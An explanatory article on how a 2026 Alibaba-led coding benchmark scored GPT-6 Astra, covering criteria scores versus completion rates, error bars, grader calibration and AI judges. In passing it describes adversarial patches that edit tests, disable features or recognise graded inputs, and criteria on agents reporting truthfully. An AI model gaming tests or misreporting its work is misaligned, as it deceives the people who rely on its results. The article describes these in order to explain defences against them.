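# The Alibaba-led coding benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra fully completed 26.4% of tasks

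## What was reported, and the terms needed to read it

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks, scored in a fixed way, that researchers use to compare AI models. In November 2026, a team from the Chinese technology company Alibaba and universities in Asia published one with 273 tasks, each requiring a complex change to existing software. The team tested ten models on it. Some were commercial products, and others were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model.

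OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first among the ten models. On average, it met 69.9% of the conditions that a finished change had to meet. It fully completed 26.4% of the tasks, or about 72 of the 273, and left something required missing or wrong in the rest.

The significance of those two numbers depends on what counts as a condition, how the graders check it, and what the model was given. A small invented request can illustrate these parts.

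### One request, from ticket to grade

Suppose a sports club keeps its accounts in a web program, and the treasurer wants the expenses in a spreadsheet. The treasurer writes a ticket, a short request to whoever maintains the program: "Please add an export button to the expenses page."

The program is kept in a repository, which contains all the files of a software project and usually the history of its changes. The club's repository might hold two hundred files, including the code for each page, the code that connects to the database, and tests that earlier developers wrote. For a benchmark, the researchers use the repository as it stood at one moment in its history, so that every model starts from the same files.

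The ticket then goes to a coding agent, a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a loop until it decides the job is done. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a controlled study of how such agents repair rule violations, describes them reading a repository, editing files, running commands and committing the result, which means recording it in the project's history. In the club's case, the agent searches for "expenses", finds the file behind the page, adds a button, and writes a function that fetches the expenses from the database and turns them into a spreadsheet file. It starts the program, requests the download, gets a file back and stops. Nobody has told it that the work is finished, so it has to judge that from the ticket and whatever it has checked.

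A language model only produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives it tools and returns the results. When the model outputs a request to open a file, for example, the harness opens the file and passes back the contents. The harness also stops the agent when time or money runs out. OpenAI's harness is Codex, and Anthropic's is Claude Code. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how far agents can speed up existing programs, used Codex for its GPT models and Claude Code for the rest, and cautions that its scores therefore compare combinations of model and harness. Likewise, any score reported for GPT-6 Astra, such as 69.9%, is for the model in a particular harness.

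Now the grading. Before any agent saw the ticket, an engineer who knows the program wrote down what a finished change must do. Each separately checked condition is an acceptance criterion, and here there are six:

1. The expenses page shows an export button.
2. Clicking it downloads a spreadsheet file with one row per expense.
3. If the treasurer has filtered the list, say to March only, the file holds only the March expenses.
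4. A description with a comma in it, such as "balls, nets", stays in one cell.
5. A club member without access to the accounts cannot get the file by typing its web address.
6. The monthly report, which draws on the same list, still works.

The ticket covers only the button and, by implication, the file. An agent could have worked out most of the rest from the code, since the expenses page already applies the filter and blocks members without access. But the agent's new function accesses the database directly and skips both steps. Its change meets criteria 1, 2, 4 and 6 and fails 3 and 5.

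Hidden tests establish this. They check the submitted code automatically, and the agent cannot see them while working. One test logs in as an ordinary member, requests the file and passes only if the request is refused. The tests are hidden because an agent that could read them could write code that satisfies those exact checks and little else. The engineer also supplies a reference solution, a change known to be correct. Running the tests on it shows that the task can be solved and that the grader works. Tests for new behavior should fail on the untouched repository, because a test for the export button that passes before the button exists cannot show whether the agent added it.

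The agent met four of the six criteria, so it scores 67% on this task. The criteria score is the average of these percentages across all tasks in a benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra's was 69.9%. The completion rate is a stricter measure, the share of tasks on which a submission meets every required criterion, so this task does not count as completed.

Real benchmarks can be built similarly. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) consists of 100 change requests by practising engineers. Each is tied to a fixed version of a real repository and has a sealed reference solution and a list of criteria that earn partial credit. The criteria carry different weights, and some are "blockers", meaning that a project's maintainer would reject a change that failed them. Under a scheme like that, the open download address would probably fail a blocker, while the ignored filter might only lower the score.

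The list of criteria can itself be at fault, so part of a failure rate can come from the tasks rather than the agent. Suppose the hidden test looks for a button labelled "Export CSV", but the agent, which never saw that label, called it "Download". The test fails even though the treasurer would have been perfectly happy with the result. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of 300 tasks from an older benchmark in which 10% of the descriptions left out information the solver needed, such as required names or exact strings. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which describes a benchmark of chained requests, reports a search for the same defect among tasks that two models had both failed, after which 294 descriptions were rewritten. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, then solved 75 of the rewritten tasks. Harness failures cut short the checks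 on the other 219, so the true number of successful repairs may be higher.

### From short functions to large changes

The tasks in early benchmarks were much smaller than adding an export button. In HumanEval and MBPP, both from 2021, the model wrote one short function from a description, and graders ran it on a few inputs. SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real repositories. Its tasks are problems reported on GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's open-source code, together with the fixes that developers made. It has 2,294 tasks, 500 of which form a widely used subset called SWE-bench Verified (*DARE*, 2026). To resolve a task, a model must make the tests that failed because of the bug pass, without breaking the tests that passed before (*Beyond Surface Metrics*, 2026). In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 resolved 89.4% of the Verified tasks and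 GPT-6 Astra 84.4%, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart. Researchers have responded with larger tasks. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks that touch many files. Alibaba also contributed to an earlier benchmark, *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can maintain a project over the long term as its requirements change.

By late 2026, the tasks had become very large. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) chains 574 steps into 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each, and tests whether agents can keep building on their own earlier code. The agents have to build or extend software such as database engines and interpreters for whole programming languages. Other benchmarks make a single request per task but check the result against far more criteria. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks collected from senior engineers and 1,287 criteria, about 21 per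 task. More than half of the criteria that decide a pass concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent reported truthfully on what it had done.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made this move between two of its own versions. Maintainers of open-source projects write its criteria for whether they would accept a change. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solutions in the new version modify 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on the old version and 42.8% on the new one, but Cognition also made the criteria stricter, so the larger changes may not explain the whole drop. The Alibaba team's 273 tasks belong with this later generation, which is reason enough to expect a score below the SWE-bench figures.

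### GPT-6 Astra and what OpenAI said about it

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and developers. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI said the model likely marked the onset of artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Much of the launch was about computer use, in which the model operates ordinary programs through the screen as a person would. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also called it "the best model for software engineering to date".

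The post backs this with six rows of scores. Two rows are versions of FrontierCode, one is a set of database migrations internal to OpenAI, and one is a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks at the command line, and DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, make up the rest. Set against the best score that the same table gives for any other company's model, they look like this:

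| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 73.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 64.9% (Claude Fable 5) |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.5% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Internal database migrations | 63.9% | 57.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 68.1 (Claude Opus 5) |

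Astra is ahead in three rows and behind in three, mostly by margins too small to mean much. The widest lead is on OpenAI's in-house test. Each score is the model's best at any effort setting, which controls how long the model works before it answers. On FrontierCode, OpenAI also gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean code, follow the project's conventions and avoid unrelated cleanup. OpenAI says it did not tune that instruction for the test.

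Outside measurements were slightly less favorable to Astra. On launch day, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of its coding index with 70, a score that OpenAI's table leaves as a dash. Astra stood out there for its efficiency, using a third of the tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) that GPT-5.6 Sol had needed. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, and on the software part of that scale, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 164 and Fable 5.1 167. Astra was clearly among the best models for coding, but the claim that it was the "best to date" was contestable from the start.

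Two of the less quotable claims in OpenAI's launch post matter more for large changes. The first is that Astra takes in new requirements without dropping the old ones, whereas earlier models tended to treat a new message from the user as a new goal and lose track of the original request or its constraints. The second is about memory. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job can fill it. Usually the model then summarises its work so far and continues from the summary, which can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. In Codex, Astra can instead keep notes across windows and search earlier windows for a requirement or a test result. If both claims hold up, they should help with tasks that have many conditions to remember. However, the note-keeping depends on Codex as well as the model, and at launch it was an experimental setting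 that users had to switch on. A benchmark that runs Astra in a different harness may well be testing it without those notes.

OpenAI released a newer model with a similar name, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, the same month as the Alibaba team's results. The 69.9% and 26.4% figures are for GPT-6 Astra and don't apply to the newer model. *ManipScope* (2026), a robotics benchmark that includes both models, shows how far the two can differ on a single task. GPT-6 Astra moved a cup onto a pad in four of five tries, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in one. GPT-6 Astra placed a box of tea on a stand in four of five tries, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all five. Five tries are far too few to rank the models, and moving cups is very different from modifying software, but a newer version doesn't guarantee a higher score on every task.

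## What 69.9% and 26.4% mean together

Both scores come from the same grading, and they differ in how they treat a task that is partly done. Take a benchmark with N tasks, where task i has k_i acceptance criteria and the submission meets c_i of them. Then:

criteria score = (c_1/k_1 + c_2/k_2 + … + c_N/k_N) / N

completion rate = (number of tasks where c_i = k_i) / N

For the treasurer's export button, k is 6 and c is 4, so the task adds 0.67 to the sum in the first formula and nothing to the count in the second.

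Because the first formula averages percentages, a task with three criteria counts as much as one with thirty. *LOLPlay* (2026), which tests AI models playing the video game League of Legends, scores its subgoals this way. The alternative is to pool the criteria from all tasks and divide the number met by the total. Suppose an agent meets both criteria of a small task and 8 of 20 on a large one. The average per task is 70%, but the pooled score is 10 out of 22, or 45%. Agents that do worse on tasks with more criteria will score lower under pooling.

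### What the two figures imply about the unfinished tasks

Suppose two hypothetical models each attempt 100 tasks with ten criteria per task. Model A meets all ten criteria on 70 tasks and none on the other 30. Model B meets seven of the ten on every task. Both have a criteria score of 70%, but A's completion rate is 70% and B's is zero. A model with a 70% criteria score can complete at most 70 of these tasks, because each completed task adds a full percentage point to the score.

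GPT-6 Astra is somewhere between A and B. If its two figures cover the same 273 tasks and every task counts equally, they also give its average on the tasks it didn't finish. The 72 or so completed tasks contribute 0.264 of the 0.699, which leaves 0.435 for the other 73.6% of tasks:

(0.699 − 0.264) / (1 − 0.264) = 0.59

On the roughly 201 unfinished tasks, the model met about 59% of the criteria on average, which would leave about four unmet on a task with ten. These tasks therefore weren't all near misses. Some may well have been, since half of them at 90% and half at 28% would also average 59%. But even if all the rest scored zero, no more than two-thirds of the unfinished tasks could have reached 90%.

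The calculation assumes that a completed task scores 100%. If a task can count as complete without meeting some optional criteria, the unfinished tasks scored slightly above 59%. For example, if completed tasks scored 95%, the unfinished ones scored 61%.

The same arithmetic gives a very different result for the video game. In *LOLPlay*, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort completed 9 of 36 tasks, or 25.0%, close to its rate on the Alibaba team's benchmark. But its subgoal score was only 40.3%, so it achieved about 20% of the subgoals on the tasks it failed. At low effort it also completed nine tasks, with a slightly lower subgoal score of 37.7%.

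### Do the errors simply multiply?

The low completion rate may follow from the criteria score, since an agent that meets each criterion about 70% of the time will rarely meet all the criteria on a long list. To test this, suppose the agent has a 0.699 probability of meeting each criterion, regardless of which others it meets. The probability of completing a task with k criteria is then 0.699^k.

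| Criteria per task | Expected completion rate | Expected completed tasks out of 273 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9% | 191 |
| 3 | 34.2% | 93 |
| 4 | 23.9% | 65 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 8 |
| 20 | 0.08% | 0 |

The expected rate equals the published 26.4% when k, the number of criteria per task, is about 3.7. If the tasks have around four criteria each, multiplication is enough to explain both scores. If they have ten, the model completed about nine times as many tasks as multiplication predicts.

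Ten criteria per task is realistic, since it is the median in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, where GPT-6 Astra averaged 63.7% and earned full credit on 23.4% of its runs. Independent errors on ten criteria would have produced a full-credit rate of about 1%. However, the tasks there have anywhere from 1 to 26 criteria, and short lists are much easier to complete. If half of the Alibaba team's tasks had 2 criteria and half had 18, the mean would still be ten, but independent errors would give a completion rate of 24.5%, and nearly all the completed tasks would be ones with 2 criteria.

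*Multi-step SWE* offers a cleaner check, because all of its tasks have at least five steps. Its strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps. If the steps were independent, it would have solved at most 5.9% of the tasks even if every task had only five steps, and about 1% at the actual average of roughly eight steps. It actually solved 18.5%. Short tasks can't explain that result, so the passed steps must be concentrated in some of the tasks.

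One possible reason is that some tasks are much easier than others, and the model may finish most of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones. Suppose each of the 273 tasks has ten criteria, and the model has a 99% chance of meeting each criterion on 79 easy tasks and a 58% chance on the other 194. The criteria score would then be 69.9% and the completion rate 26.5%, almost exactly the published figures. The model would finish about 90% of the easy tasks and less than 1% of the hard ones. Many other splits would also fit the published figures.

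Several failures within a task can also have the same cause. The export function in the treasurer's program queried the database directly, which broke both the filter and the access check.

Repeated attempts help separate these explanations, because a new attempt gives the agent another chance to avoid an unlucky decision but doesn't make the task easier. If Claude Opus 5.5 had an 18.5% chance on every task in *Multi-step SWE*, it would solve 56% of them at least once in four attempts, but it solved only 31.9%. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were solved by none of the nine models. Difficulty explains much of the bunching there, though luck still plays a part, since Gemini 4 Argon's solve rate was 10.1% but it solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once.

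*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), a study of long command-line tasks, divides each task into six segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed a typical segment 88% of the time and completed all six in 47% of runs. GLM-5.3-Flash passed a typical segment 74% of the time and completed all six in 16%. Those totals are very nearly 0.88^6 and 0.74^6, but this doesn't show that errors are independent. Each segment's rate covers only the runs that reached it, and such rates always multiply to the final share. GPT-6 Astra's 69.9% also includes criteria from tasks where the model had already failed something else, so raising it to a power only works if the criteria are independent.

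### How precise the figures are

Another set of 273 similar tasks would have given somewhat different scores. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger imagined pool and estimates how far the score could be from the average for the whole pool. When each of n tasks is either passed or failed, the standard error of the pass rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.264 and n = 273, it is 2.7 percentage points. With one run per task, the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, is roughly 21% to 32%, or 58 to 86 completed tasks.

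Tasks can earn partial credit on the criteria score, so its margin needs a more general formula, one that uses the spread of the task scores. The two averages aren't enough to calculate that spread, but they do limit it. The margin on the 69.9% would be narrowest, at about 2 points either way, if every unfinished task scored exactly 59%. The pass-or-fail formula gives 5.4 points, which is effectively the widest it could be.

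These ranges treat the tasks as independent draws, but coding benchmarks often take several tasks from the same repository. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which tests small coding agents, found that the share of solved runs varied from 53% in one repository to zero in three others, although those three had only one to three tasks each. Its rule for deciding whether a change to an agent helps therefore treats each repository as a cluster. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller got a standard error three times as large after accounting for this kind of grouping. If many of the 273 tasks share repositories, the range of 21% to 32% is probably too narrow.

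Running each task several times reduces the part of the error that comes from chance differences between runs of the same task, but only adding more tasks can reduce the rest. In Miller's example, which assumes that difficulty is evenly spread, a second run of each task cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

When two models have attempted the same tasks, Miller recommends comparing them by subtracting their scores task by task. If each model had a standard error of 2.7 points and their scores were treated as unrelated, the difference between them would have a margin of error of 7.4 points. Subtracting task by task would shrink that margin to 5.2 points if the models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.5. Two models can therefore have overlapping ranges and still differ by more than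 chance would explain.

### Which score to go by

The main argument for partial credit is that a nearly complete change still saves a developer work. The usual reply is that the developer has to find the missing part without the researchers' hidden tests.

As a made-up example, suppose a change with ten criteria takes ten hours to write by hand, checking each criterion takes half an hour, and supplying a missing one takes an hour. The developer can't know in advance that an agent's change is flawless, so even a flawless one takes five hours to check and saves five. A change that meets nine of the ten criteria saves four hours, so partial credit seems fair. But a change that meets six, about the average for GPT-6 Astra's unfinished tasks, takes nine hours to check and repair and saves only one. If checking takes an hour per criterion, even the flawless change saves nothing. The example also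 favors the agent, since the parts it leaves out are probably harder than average.

All of this assumes that somebody checks the code. The treasurer can't read code and would see only that the button works. For that club, a change that meets four of the six criteria would leak its accounts, so the 26.4% completion rate is the better guide. It is also the better guide for any company that lets agents deploy code without review.

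Partial credit also has technical weaknesses. The score depends on how finely the author divides the work. If the engineer split the filter criterion into separate ones for date, category and member, the treasurer's agent would fail all three. It would meet four of eight criteria instead of four of six, so its score would drop from 67% to 50% for the same code. The completion rate wouldn't change. An agent can also earn credit for doing nothing, because the monthly report already works before the agent starts. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* prevents this by requiring the untouched repository to fail every weighted criterion. Finally, an agent can earn partial credit for an application that doesn't work. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), which has agents build the visible side of web applications, an application that fails its build or runtime checks gets zero for application success but can still earn points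 on the other measures for criteria that graders can verify from the source code.

On the other hand, the completion rate is very sensitive to mistakes in the criteria. If each task has ten criteria and 2% of all criteria reject correct work, about 18% of tasks become impossible to complete, while the criteria score falls by at most about two points. All-or-nothing scoring also barely distinguishes weaker models. Four of the seven models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. Their partial-credit scores range from 32.2% to 40.0%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead.

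Many benchmarks use a compromise. Heiner and colleagues require every important criterion to pass but never fail a change over a minor one. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* limits partial credit. Failing a blocker caps the score, for example at 60%, and breaking a "gate", such as the rule against altering the project's own tests, reduces it to zero. Under those rules, with equal weights and the access check as a blocker, the treasurer's export would score 60% instead of 67%. That seems high for a page that lets any member see the club's accounts by typing in the address.

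## How a large code change is broken into criteria and graded

Caps like that one must be set before any agent sees the ticket, and the score depends on them as well as on the agent's code. Two benchmarks from November 2026, the same month as the Alibaba team's results, have rules documented in detail, and GPT-6 Astra was tested on both. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* uses code for nearly all of its checking, while sudo L7, by Heiner and colleagues, uses another language model.

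### From a ticket to a weighted list

The tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* come from engineers in the network of Toptal, which supplies freelance experts. Each engineer chooses a project they know well and picks one commit, a saved state of the repository, as the starting point. They submit a draft with the ticket and a plan listing the checks and which of them must pass. A reviewer must approve the draft before the engineer builds anything. Reviewers reject drafts that include instructions on how the agent should do the job, rely only on an AI judge, or pose a problem the engineer hasn't solved. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, and the final 100 tasks come from 17 of them.

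The median ticket has 148 words, while the median reference solution changes 471 lines, so the agent has to work out most of the change from the code. A task may depend on something the ticket leaves out, such as an undocumented convention, only if the agent can discover it in the repository. A hidden test that looks for a button labelled "Export CSV" would break this rule if nothing in the ticket or the code pointed to that label.

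The agent works offline in a container that holds the project and the tools needed to run it. The container omits the project's later history, and the agent doesn't have permission to read the directory with the reference solution and the grader. The engineers also keep their changes unpublished, so a model shouldn't have seen the answers in training.

The grader itself is a list of named criteria with weights that add up to 1. Most of them are small programs that use the finished software from outside, for example by saving a document and reading it back. Engineers avoid checking the internals, so that any reasonable design can earn full credit. Ten tasks also have a criterion that a language model judges, but these make up less than 1% of the benchmark's total weight. If c_i is the score on criterion i, from 0 to 1, and w_i is its weight, then:

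run score = w_1·c_1 + w_2·c_2 + … + w_k·c_k

The caps for failed blockers and the zeros for failed gates override this sum. Only 14 of the tasks have gates.

### Testing the grader before the agents

Graders can have bugs, so each one must correctly score three versions of the repository before its task enters *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. The reference solution must score 1, with every criterion passing. The untouched repository and a copy with only an added comment must both score 0, with every criterion failing. The engineer also runs a strong model on the task five times. Five scores of 0 call for an investigation, because either a broken grader or a very hard task could produce them.

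Two of the sports club's six criteria, the monthly report and the access check, would fail this calibration. The monthly report already works, and an ordinary member can't download a file that doesn't exist yet. The engineer could turn the monthly report into a gate and rewrite the access check to pass only if the treasurer gets the file and the member doesn't.

That leaves five criteria, each weighted 0.2. The agent's export earns 0.6 for the button, the file and the comma. If the access check is a blocker with a cap of 0.6, failing it doesn't lower the score further. A blocker lowers the score more when the rest of the change is good. If the agent had also got the filter right, it would have earned 0.8, and the cap would have reduced that to 0.6.

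The results of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* mostly fit this. Caps and gates together lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 3.7 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 2.9. Most of the weaker models lost less, although Grok 4.6, which came last, also lost 2.9. Caps lowered the score of 7.8% of all runs, and gates reduced another 2.3% to zero. The overall effect is small, but it can be large on a single task. On a task about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a job-queue project, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored almost 35 points lower on the whole benchmark, averaged 75.6%.

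Calibration on the reference and the untouched code covers only the two ends of the scale. Some tasks therefore come with control patches (a patch is a set of code changes), which test how the grader scores a correct solution that looks nothing like the reference, or a wrong one that looks finished. Thirty-five tasks have an alternative correct solution that must pass, 42 have a lazy patch that must score low, and 30 have an adversarial patch that must fail. An adversarial patch might edit the tests, switch off the feature under test or recognise the graded inputs. In the club example, it might ignore the database and return exactly the spreadsheet that the test expects.

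The grading is weakest on the 65 tasks without an alternative solution. There, an agent that solves the problem in its own way is protected from being wrongly failed mainly by a senior engineer's review of the grader and some trial runs, which every task received. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which has agents build software from incomplete client requirements, goes further by requiring, on all 100 of its tasks, that a second correct implementation pass and a deliberately wrong one fail. But each wrong version breaks only one requirement, so about four-fifths of the 512 requirements across those tasks were never tested with a deliberate violation.

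A grader that gives partial credit must also rank unfinished work correctly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for this. Besides trying to cheat their own grader, each task's creators write four different solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%.

### The two leaders, run by run

Seven models attempted the *ExpertCrowd-SWE* tasks five times each in the same harness, producing 3,495 scored runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored well above Claude Fable 5.1, which was third with 46.5%.

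| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| Runs with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once in five runs | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full credit on all five runs | 9 | 15 |
| Average score counting only the best of five runs | 80.9% | 71.4% |
| Mean standard deviation of scores within a task | 13.6 points | 7.3 points |

The 3.6-point gap in average score could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from 1.4 points in Astra's favor to 9.7 in Opus's. The models differ more clearly in consistency. Astra had 117 perfect runs out of 500, and 75 came from the 15 tasks it finished every time. Opus had 133, but only 45 came from tasks it always finished. Opus more often than Astra finished a task on some runs and failed it on others.

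*ExpertCrowd-SWE* recommends Opus to users who can try several times and check the results, and Astra to users who need a single attempt to be right. The first recommendation makes sense, but the second is harder to follow because a single Opus run was slightly more likely to be perfect. Astra's consistency would help mainly if the user already knew which kinds of task it can finish.

Astra's scores on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* are also close to its 69.9% and 26.4% on the Alibaba team's benchmark. Its imperfect runs on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* averaged about 53%, compared with about 59% for its unfinished tasks on the Alibaba benchmark. But Toptal selected its 100 tasks because they were hard for current models, so similar scores don't mean that the tasks are equally difficult.

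### When the request says very little

An *ExpertCrowd-SWE* ticket is short but describes the intended result, while a sudo L7 request may be only "Make this faster" or "We have a security audit coming up. Fix our password protection." Software engineers at staff level or above, who are expected to help decide what to build, wrote sudo L7's 60 tasks, 38 of which use private code that companies run in production. Heiner and colleagues started every task from a point where a leading model had failed, so the low scores on sudo L7 are partly by design too.

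One request is to fix a typo in a configuration file. The fix is trivial, but deploying it could replace the load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers. The agent has to notice this and warn the user before anyone deploys the change. A test of the corrected file would pass with or without the warning.

The 1,287 criteria therefore cover the agent's conduct and its final report as well as its code. All but the 90 that give extra credit have one of four severities:

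- **Crux** (69 criteria): the point of the task.
- **Critical** (305): missing it sinks the work.
- **Major** (632): missing it may sink the work.
- **Minor** (191): worth getting right, but rarely decisive.

An attempt passes only if it fully meets every crux and critical criterion, about six per task. The other 71% of the criteria, including all the major ones, don't affect the published pass rate.

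The grader, GPT-6 Sol, is itself an agent and runs in Codex. After an attempt, it reads the full record of what the tested agent did, inspects the code and can run it. For some tasks it can also open the application in a browser. Notes from the task's author point it to the relevant files and lines. On 44 tasks it also gets the output of automatic checks, usually the project's own tests, which it treats as evidence but does not have to follow. It marks each criterion as a pass, a partial or a fail and cites its reasons. It never sees the severities, which Heiner and colleagues apply afterwards, so they can change the pass rule without grading everything again.

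Nineteen models made three attempts at each task. Claude Fable 5.2 led with a pass rate of 52.2%, and GPT-6 Astra was sixth with 31.1%, or 56 of its 180 attempts. Astra's figure has a margin of error of between 7 and 12 points, depending on how much its three attempts at the same task agree. Chance could explain its gaps to GPT-6.1 Sol in fourth place (33.9%) and Claude Fable 5.1 in fifth (32.2%), but not its gap to the leader.

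### Would an engineer have given the same verdicts?

Heiner and colleagues compared three possible graders, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with human engineers. On five tasks, two engineers went through the same 293 verdicts, each about one criterion in one attempt. The second engineer and Gemini 4 Argon each agreed with the first engineer on 85% of the verdicts, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each agreed on 86%.

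By that measure, a model is as good a grader as a second engineer. But where all three models agreed, both engineers saw the models' verdict before giving their own, which probably raised the figures. GPT-6 Sol, which grades the leaderboard, wasn't one of the three, although an internal comparison had rated it on par with the best graders. The models also differed more when judging which of two attempts was better. Gemini 4 Argon and the second engineer each agreed with the first engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, while GPT-6 Astra agreed on only 9. Fifteen pairs is a very small sample, but a grader can evidently be right about most criteria and still be unreliable at picking the better attempt.

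Agreement of 86% also means less when a single verdict can decide the result. If a task has six decisive criteria and disagreements fall at random, the model and the engineer will agree on all six only 40% of the time (0.86^6). They will agree on the overall result more often than that, because an attempt that fails one criterion fails overall. But if an attempt deserves to pass, a mistake on any of the six verdicts will fail it. Two engineers grading the same attempt would have the same problem.

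### Criteria without any tests

A company that wants to compare agents on its own code may lack suitable tests or a simple way to run them. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026), an agent explores a repository and writes a checklist, or rubric, for the task. The paper uses the rubric to choose the best of several patches without running them. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko et al., 2026) adapts the method to score patches.

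In their version, the agent sees the repository as it was before the change and writes a list of weighted criteria, usually about ten, with weights from 1 to 3. It is told how many lines the reference solution changes, which sets the approximate length of the list, but it doesn't see the solution itself. A second model then gets the task description, the patch and the criteria, and answers yes or no to each criterion. It can't open other files or run anything. The rubric costs about 25 cents per task, and each verdict on a patch costs about half a cent.

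Gerek and colleagues tried this on 7,291 patches from SWE-bench Verified whose test results were already known. When they compared a patch that passed the tests with one that failed them on the same task, the passing patch scored higher on the rubric about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. The scores are therefore useful for ranking patches, but they would be a poor basis for a completion rate. Only 59 of the 500 reference solutions, all of which the projects had accepted, met every criterion on their own rubric. An all-or-nothing rule would have failed the other 88%, although some of those may have real shortcomings. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* rejects any task whose reference solution misses even one criterion.

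The scores also depend on which rubric the agent writes. When it wrote new rubrics for the same tasks, a patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average. The tasks are small repairs, with a median of seven changed lines in the reference solution, so the results may not carry over to changes of several hundred lines.

### How tests and judges go wrong

In some cases where the rubrics and the tests disagreed, the tests were clearly at fault. One task in Django, a web framework, describes a crash that occurs when someone enters an out-of-range year. The hidden test requires the program to return the text "0-0-0", which the description never mentions. Thirteen of fifteen systems dealt with the crash by extending the code that already handled other bad dates, and nine of those patches met every criterion on the rubric, but none of the fifteen systems passed the test.

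Tests can also be too lenient. Another Django task was to stop the framework from using a default sort order when it groups records. One patch removed the whole mechanism, so the framework also ignored sort orders that developers had explicitly requested. The patch passed the tests, which covered only the default, but failed a rubric criterion that covered explicit sort orders.

The judge itself makes other kinds of mistakes. In the astronomy library Astropy, one patch scored 0.943 even though it contained a malformed line that stopped the code from loading. Running any test would have exposed the error. On a third Django task, four patches made the same effective change and nothing else, but three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24.

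Letting the judge run code should help with the first kind of mistake, but it doesn't make the judge reliable. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude models review 90 Django patches and let them write and run their own tests. All the patches had passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no combination of model and effort accepted fewer.

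This was a deliberately hard sample, since every wrong patch had already got past one set of tests. The reviewers also had only the problem report to go on, whereas the sudo L7 grader has an expert's checklist and notes. And the stricter standard is itself in doubt. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the report may not require what the failing test checks, so accepting them may have been reasonable. (Claude Opus 5.5 made that assessment too, which is a bit awkward.)

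A judge's errors matter more for a ranking if they favor some agents over others. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) kept the judges fixed, varied the agents, and found that the judges accepted more failed patches from more capable agents. In eight of 60 comparisons between two versions of an agent, the judge's verdicts alone would have indicated an improvement that the tests couldn't establish.

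Gerek and colleagues found a similar pattern but interpreted it differently. For the weakest of their fifteen systems, passing patches scored 0.48 higher than failing ones, while for the strongest the gap was only 0.06. They take this to mean that better systems' failed patches are closer to correct. The test results partly support this, since the share of failed patches that passed at least some of the tests for the fix rose from 3.8% for the weakest system to 29.8% for the strongest. Both explanations are probably partly right, because a nearly correct patch deserves a high partial score and is also easy to mistake for a correct one. Such mistakes do little harm to a criteria score but would inflate the best models' completion rates.

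Graders can also be too strict, often because of how the task is described. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers reviewed 58 verdicts from a grader and rated 40 as correct, 13 as arguable and 5 as wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed a patch for a task whose description left out details of the accepted change.

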